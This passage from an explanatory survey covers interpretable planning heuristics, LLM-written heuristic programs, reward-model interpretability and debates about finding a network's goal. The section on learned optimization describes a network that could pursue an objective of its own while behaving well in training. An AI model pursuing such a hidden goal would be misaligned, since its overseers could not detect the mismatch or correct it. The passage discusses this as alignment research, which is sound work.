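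The learned formulas are sometimes less obvious than the handwritten ones. The Spanner formula measures progress by counting the empty locations behind the man instead of the distance ahead. Several formulas can also be equally short, so the solver's choice between them may be arbitrary.

The method did not scale to Blocksworld. A handwritten formula with four features works there, but its longest description is so complex that the solver would have to choose among about two million candidates. For Sokoban, a formula with both properties probably cannot exist. Such a formula would make it possible to solve every solvable level in polynomial time, but Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and few researchers expect PSPACE-complete problems to be solvable that quickly.

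### Heuristics written by language models

A language model can write a heuristic as an ordinary program, which need not be a weighted sum. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, gave models a prompt with the domain's rules, two training problems, example heuristics for two other domains, parts of the planner's code and a checklist. For each domain, they sent the same prompt 25 times, ran every resulting Python program in greedy search on 99 training problems, and kept the one that solved the most, breaking ties by speed. A faulty heuristic cannot produce an invalid plan, because the planner applies the rules.

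The 720 test problems came from eight domains, and many were far larger than the training problems. The largest Blocksworld problem had 488 blocks, compared with 29 in training. The table includes the standard heuristic FF for comparison. FF estimates the cost of solving a simplified problem in which actions never make a fact false.

| Heuristic | Planner's language | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
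| FF | Python | 243 |
| FF | C++ | 295 |
| Best of six standard heuristics | C++ | 324 |
| Weisfeiler-Leman features | C++ | 371 |
| Programs by the model DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |

Python runs much more slowly than C++, so the last result is stronger than it looks, but it varied by domain. The R1 programs solved 66 of 90 Blocksworld problems, while FF solved 24 in the same planner. In Floortile, where robots paint a floor, the R1 programs solved only 4 problems and FF solved 10.

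### One program, line by line

The program that R1 wrote for Blocksworld is short enough to follow completely.

1. For each block in the goal, it records what should be underneath, which is either another block or the table.
2. It records what is under each block now, which blocks stand on it, and which block the arm holds.
3. If the arm holds a block that the goal mentions, it adds 1.
4. For every other block in the goal, it compares what is underneath with what should be. If they differ, it counts all the blocks above and adds 2 × (that number + 1).

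In the three-block example, B should be on C but is on the table with one block above it, so h = 2 × 2 = 4, the exact cost. Over the rest of the plan, h is 2, 2, 1 and 0, while the exact cost is 3, 2, 1 and 0. Putting A on the table does not lower h, because the program adds nothing for a held block without a goal.

Reading the program also reveals larger errors. In a tower of ten blocks that all stand on the wrong thing, step 4 counts the top block ten times, once for itself and once for each block below it. The program's estimate is 110, but 40 actions are always enough to take down ten blocks and restack them. The program can also underestimate. Suppose the goal is A on B and B on C, and A already stands on B, which is on the table. The program treats A as correctly placed and returns 4. But A has to come off before B can move, so the shortest plan takes 6 actions. Finding errors like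 these in a neural network would have required tests or a solver.

### Do the comments match the code?

The program begins with a long comment explaining how it works. One line states that blocks not mentioned in the goal do not affect the heuristic, which is false. In the three-block example, the goal does not mention A, but A adds 2 to the estimate because it stands on B. The code's behavior is better than what the comment describes, because A has to move.

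Step 3 could mislead a reader in a similar way. The code appears to check whether the held block is in its goal position, but a held block never is, so the test always succeeds.

The opening comment in the Spanner program lists six steps but omits the penalty of 1,000,000 for each nut without a spanner. A short comment beside the line that adds the penalty does describe it. The penalty steers the search away from states with too few spanners, which probably explains why the program solved 70 of 90 problems while each standard heuristic solved 30. FF cannot detect this kind of dead end, because in its simplified problem a used spanner still works.

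These mismatches are not surprising, because the prompt asked for a detailed opening comment partly to make the model reason before writing the code. The comment is therefore closer to a plan than to a description of the finished program. A reader can still treat it as a hypothesis and check it by changing a state and running the code.

### Correcting a heuristic with counterexamples

Later work uses failures of this kind to improve the programs. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) ask for a heuristic with a weaker version of the property that Francès and colleagues proved. The heuristic has to offer a further improving step only in states that a search can reach by improving steps. A checker runs each program on the training problems. When it finds a state where the search would get stuck, it returns that state and the values of its successors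 to the model, which then rewrites the program.

In one Blocksworld problem, b1 stands on b2 and b3 on b4, and the goal is to swap b1 and b3. The first program returned 4 at the start but 5 after either possible move, so the search was stuck. The program detected that the two blocks were in each other's way only after the arm had lifted one of them. The rewritten program detects this from the start and returns the exact values, 6 at the start and 5 after the first move.

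The method needed an average of 3.4 programs per domain instead of 25. The resulting heuristics solved 623 of 900 test problems with hill climbing, which only moves to a better state. The earlier method, rerun with the same newer language model, solved 573 with greedy search, and FF solved 298. In 2,700 test runs, the new heuristics got stuck only once; the other failures were timeouts. This is strong evidence but not proof, because the checker covered only training problems and accepted a program if it found no violation within 30 seconds.

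Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that unrestricted Python is harder to interpret and verify than a weighted sum of fixed features. *LeanPlan*, described earlier, removes part of this difficulty by having the model write a proof along with the program.

### Readable models or explanations after the fact

The main argument for readable models is that a formula that is itself the heuristic shows exactly how the values arise, while a later explanation of a network can be wrong. In Spanner, for example, the formula includes the number of abandoned spanners and its weight, so no probe or intervention is needed to find out whether the heuristic uses that number. Francès and colleagues add that logical features make it possible to reason about whether a heuristic is correct, which is much harder with a neural network.

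In planning, there is little evidence that readable models perform worse. Chen and colleagues report that their models had up to 100 times fewer parameters than the best deep-learning models for planning and trained up to 1,000 times faster. Theirs was also the first learned planner to beat FF under fair competition conditions, although it solved as many problems as LAMA, a stronger standard planner, or more in only four of ten domains. Chess suggests that readable models do perform worse, since Stockfish's developers replaced a readable formula with a network. The difference may come from how the problems are described. A planning domain comes with a short list of relations that people chose because they matter, while the rules of chess leave out important concepts such as king safety.

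Another reply is that a readable form does not guarantee understanding. Several thousand colour weights are no easier to understand than a small network, and a false comment can mislead someone who never checks the code. A reader can also know every step of a calculation without knowing how a search that uses it will behave. The Blocksworld program that got stuck on the swap was readable, but its fault became clear only when it was run on a concrete problem.

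A readable heuristic is also limited by the vocabulary its features are built from. In Gripper, where robots carry balls between rooms, the standard description does not record which robot a gripper belongs to, so with several robots, no logical feature can count the balls carried by those already in the target room. A network that learns its own features might get around such a gap, and it might also find patterns that nobody has named. Someone who wants to learn those patterns from AlphaZero has to study the network after training, because a model limited to known concepts would have left them out.

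## What carries over to other neural networks

Most of the methods described so far need only a network's inputs, activations and outputs, so researchers can apply them to any neural network. How much researchers can learn from them depends on the task. Board games and puzzles are unusually convenient because their rules are exact, a computer can often find the right answers, people have already defined many useful concepts, and each state has a short list of legal moves. Language models mostly lack these advantages, which weakens some methods more than others.

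### What is missing in language

Metamorphic tests depend on exact rules, such as the rule that a chess position and its mirror image have the same value. The closest equivalent for a language model is a pair of paraphrases, but two sentences seldom mean exactly the same thing, so different answers to them don't prove an error. Castling caused a similar problem for some pairs of chess positions, but with sentences it affects nearly every pair. Proofs are even harder to carry over, because the proof for the Miconic heuristic covered each type of action that could change the state, and nobody has a comparable list for a conversation.

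Arithmetic and a few other language tasks have exact rules, and researchers often choose them for that reason. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching where the light is best. They warn that it gives a misleading impression of how hard other tasks would be to study. The same warning applies to work on chess and Sokoban, which also have exact rules.

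Probes need labelled examples. Stockfish 8 could label any number of positions with their king safety, but no program can reliably label sentences as deceptive, so people have to write or judge the examples. Sharkey and colleagues note that this can take a lot of work for a single concept. Labels for unnamed features are also harder to check than in chess, where a program can test a label such as "square that an opposing rook defends" on millions of positions. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which people gave the same direction in the activations very different meanings, depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

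The list of moves helped researchers decide where to look. In Leela, Jenner and colleagues could look for a later move on its target square. A language model has no corresponding place to look for a word it may write later. It also has far more possible outputs. Meta's Llama 3 language models choose among about 128,000 tokens at each step, so there are about 16 billion possible two-token answers.

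Methods that intervene on activations carry over best, because they need only an output to measure. Sandmann and colleagues took the logit lens from research on language models and used it on Leela. Methods that replace activations with readable features are harder to apply to large networks. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that training one such set of features for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours on graphics processors. They add that a mechanism missing from the reconstruction may still exist in the original network.

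These difficulties would matter less if findings from small networks carried over to large ones. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features and circuits recur across models and tasks. The four retrained Sokoban networks developed similar path channels, which supports a narrow version of the hypothesis. But they all had the same design and were trained on the same task, so they provide little evidence about what a language model contains.

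### Reward models

The closest counterpart to a learned evaluation function in language is a reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, the reward. Developers then train a chatbot to give responses with high rewards. The reward model itself learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. If it gives the preferred response a score of r₁ and the other a score of r₂, the usual loss is

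log(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

Chrestien and colleagues' ranking loss for planning has the same form. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so only the difference between them matters. In planning the correct order comes from a solved problem, but here it comes from a person's judgement, which another person might not share, and there is no exact value to compare the scores with.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead scored every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They did this with ten leading open reward models. Those built on Llama 3 have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000.

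Two models from the same developer scored words quite differently. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words like "love" and "wonder", and its lowest mainly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama gave its highest score to "freedom", and its lowest mainly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some terms for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words occur more often in the responses that people reject, which is plausible, but confirming it would require the training data.

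The paper also compares the models' rankings with 1.8 million choices that visitors to a website made between pairs of things, people and concepts. On average, a model agreed with the visitors about the order of roughly 64% of pairs, and two models agreed with each other on about 78% (rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.55). The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models put it around 320th. These differences don't measure the models' errors, because the visitors were not a representative group, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question.

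Disagreement between models is evidence of error even without a human standard. When two models rank a pair of items in opposite orders, one of them must be wrong by any standard that ranks one item above the other. If they disagree on 22% of pairs, their average error rate by such a standard is at least 11%. The same reasoning proves that a chess engine has made an error when it gives two equivalent positions different values.

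Other comparisons are weaker evidence. When the researchers also asked for the worst thing ever, many tokens scored badly on both questions and a few, such as "depends", scored well on both. These scores are not necessarily mistakes, because a fragment of code answers neither question and "depends" is a cautious reply to either.

According to the paper's summary, the models also overvalue frequent words. After the researchers allowed for how positive or negative each word is, the effect was statistically significant in eight of the ten models for "worst", five for "greatest" and only two for "best". Single-token responses are unlike most of the text reward models learn from, so some scores may be as unreliable as a chess network's evaluation of a nearly empty board.

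### Where the preferences come from

A later paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" to the language models on which the reward models were built. It used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). Over 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did when the question was positive, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before training on human preferences.

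To rule out other causes, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with the same data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training on 77,000 preference pairs, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In a separate series with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another source, more data reduced the gap, and the researchers estimate that largely removing it takes about 100,000 pairs or more. Two reward models that other developers trained on over 630,000 pairs still had a large gap, but their training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

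These results show that the training target does not fully determine a learned evaluation. The preference data probably contain few direct choices between freedom and love, so the starting weights can determine which one a model scores higher. The tic-tac-toe agents had a related problem in positions they seldom reached in training. Exact values showed which of their outputs were wrong, but there are no such values for judging the difference between the two families of models here.

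### Looking inside a reward model

The final step of most reward models is simpler than that of a chess network. The reward is a weighted sum of the last activations, and those activations are the sum of what each layer added. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, uses this to divide the reward exactly among the layers' attention and feed-forward stages. In one 32-layer model, the last feed-forward stage made one of the ten largest contributions in at least 198 of 200 response pairs for each quality tested, such as helpfulness.

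Nadaf then swapped each stage's activations between the better and the worse response and measured how much the reward changed. The size of a stage's contribution did not predict the effect of the swap. Across the 64 stages, the average rank correlation between contribution and swap effect was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in another. In one comparison, the last feed-forward stage contributed most, at 5.6 points, but swapping the first feed-forward stage had the largest effect, at 30.3.

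The two measures can easily differ. Suppose an early layer detects an insult and stores the result where it doesn't directly affect the final sum, and a late layer turns that result into a penalty of 5 points. The division attributes the whole penalty to the late layer, but changing the early layer's output can change the reward just as much.

The figure of 30.3 needs more caution because the average difference in reward between the better and worse responses was only 6.4 points in that model. The swap probably created a combination of activations that no real text would produce. The correlations also come from a single pair of responses for each of three qualities in each model, a limit Nadaf acknowledges. The results are a good reason to test contributions with interventions, but they don't reliably measure how often the two disagree.

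The same paper shows how hard it is to isolate a concept in language. For each of six concepts, Nadaf derived a direction from the activations on pairs of contrasting responses, then added it to the model's activations. In the first model, the confidence direction raised the reward by 0.77 points per unit and the hedging direction raised it by 0.71. These concepts are nearly opposites, so both directions may contain something more general, such as the quality of the writing.

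Some researchers build readability into the reward model instead. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a model that computes its reward from sparse features whose weights a person can adjust, and reports that it outperformed ordinary reward models on a range of tasks. *SAFER* (2025) applies similar features to existing reward models to study how they evaluate safety. In both cases, a person still has to find out what each feature means, as with Leela's.

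### Whether a goal can be found and replaced

Reward models explicitly output how good something is. A chatbot or a game-playing policy may not, and researchers dispute whether such a network contains a goal that someone could read. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) raised the safety concern behind this dispute. Training selects networks for how well they do on the training data, so a network could learn to search for plans that serve an objective of its own, as long as those plans also do well in training. If the exit is the only green square in every training maze, a network that seeks exits and one that seeks green squares behave identically, and no test on similar mazes can tell them apart. Inner alignment means making the network's own objective match the training objective, and outer alignment means choosing the right training objective.

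Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed to solve the inner problem directly.

1. Find the network's internal concept for what people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the internal process that searches for plans.
3. Change the network so that this process searches for plans that achieve that concept.

The proposal assumes that the network represents the world in concepts people can recognise, and that it contains a general search process that can take a new target. It leaves outer alignment unsolved. Wentworth also thinks the proposal isn't robust enough for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

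Critics in the discussion below the proposal doubted the second assumption. In A*, for example, the heuristic depends on the goal. Suppose a corridor has squares numbered 0 to 10, every step has length 1, and A* starts on square 5 with a heuristic that gives the distance to square 10. If someone moves the goal to square 0 but leaves the heuristic unchanged, squares 5 to 10 all have f = 5, while square 4 has f = 1 + 6 = 7 and the new goal has f = 5 + 10 = 15. A* therefore expands all ten other squares before it selects the goal. With the right heuristic, it would expand five. In a problem of realistic size, A* with the old heuristic might never reach the goal.

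Another critic gave the example of Stockfish, whose speed depends on knowledge about which moves tend to win. If its goal were instead to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, this knowledge would help little and its endgame tables would be useless. Learning equally good heuristics for the new goal would probably require separate training. The critic expects training to favour methods specialised for one goal because they are much faster than general ones.

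Wentworth replied that a program can generate heuristics automatically by relaxing the problem. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, which works for any start and goal. In this view, many heuristics depend on the environment but not on the goal. One reply to the Stockfish example was that, although specialised systems would be faster, they would not be the general systems that pose most of the risk.

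The planning research described earlier supports part of this reply. The standard heuristic FF uses a relaxed problem and works for any goal. The Blocksworld program that a language model wrote is specialised to one domain, but it takes the desired arrangement of blocks as an input, and it solved far more problems than FF. AlphaZero is evidence for the critics' view. Its search is an ordinary program outside the network, so nobody has to look for it, and a programmer could easily make it score finished games by counting pawns. But the value head and policy head would still guide the search towards winning. The difference may be that the planning heuristics had to handle many goals from the start, while AlphaZero had only one.

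Wentworth later explained that a search process may call itself on smaller problems, and that only the outermost call would need a new target. One critic agreed that a network could work this way, but still expected most systems to rely mainly on knowledge of their training domain and only a little on search. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so much of its skill would have to lie in choosing which plans to consider.

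No experiment described so far has carried out the proposal. Taufeeque and colleagues could change the next step of a Sokoban plan, which is easier than making the network plan for a different goal in every level. Being able to read a target would be useful even if nobody could change it. Another commenter suggested that developers could check the target during training and restart training if it was wrong.

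### Networks as collections of simple rules

A network may also have no search process to find. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a forum post, proposes that networks are best understood as large collections of "heuristics", meaning simple local functions learned from the training data. "Simple rules" is a clearer name for these, because in search a heuristic is an estimate of the remaining cost. According to the post, a network can handle unfamiliar inputs by combining its rules in new ways, though the post does not rule out some form of search.

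The most detailed evidence comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to find which parts of four language models matter for completing prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the middle and late layers were enough to keep most of the performance. One of these neurons responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range more likely.

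An invented example shows how such rules could produce an exact answer. Suppose one rule adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 gets all three points, and no step does the subtraction digit by digit.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of rules, and they conclude that an unordered combination of these rules explains most of the model's accuracy. The 91% is hard to judge alone, because a neuron needed only a partial match with a type (an overlap above 0.6), and some unimportant neurons might match one too. They also ran a stronger test, in which they removed all the neurons of one type and compared accuracy on prompts that fit the rule with accuracy on prompts that don't. If the rules are separate,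 accuracy should fall mostly on the prompts that fit.

Other small networks have learned something more compact. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock-like scale by using a Fourier transform, a single method that covers every input. The evidence does not always show which description of a network is right, even when the task has exact rules. Barez and colleagues describe small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team explained the learned method with representation theory, a second explained it with cosets, and a third showed that both explanations were incomplete.

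The collection view is also hard to refute if any simple local function counts as a rule, because every neural network consists of simple operations. In the Sokoban network, for example, each kernel is a simple local function, but together the kernels build a plan. Jenner and colleagues contrast look-ahead with "collections of simple heuristics", though a network could look ahead using such a collection.

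In a more testable version of the view, the rules work separately and no shared process organises them. If so, removing one rule should cause errors only where that rule applies, and the network should fail on combinations that its rules don't cover. A single component that does the same job on all kinds of inputs would count against this version, as would a single repair that works far outside the training range, such as the change that let the Sokoban network solve a 40 × 40 level.

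If this version is true of a network, the network has no single target to replace. To learn what the network pursues, someone would have to examine many rules and how they combine in each kind of situation. However, failing to find a search process would not prove this version. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report such results narrowly, saying which parts of the network they examined and with what tools, because the process may be in a part they didn't examine.
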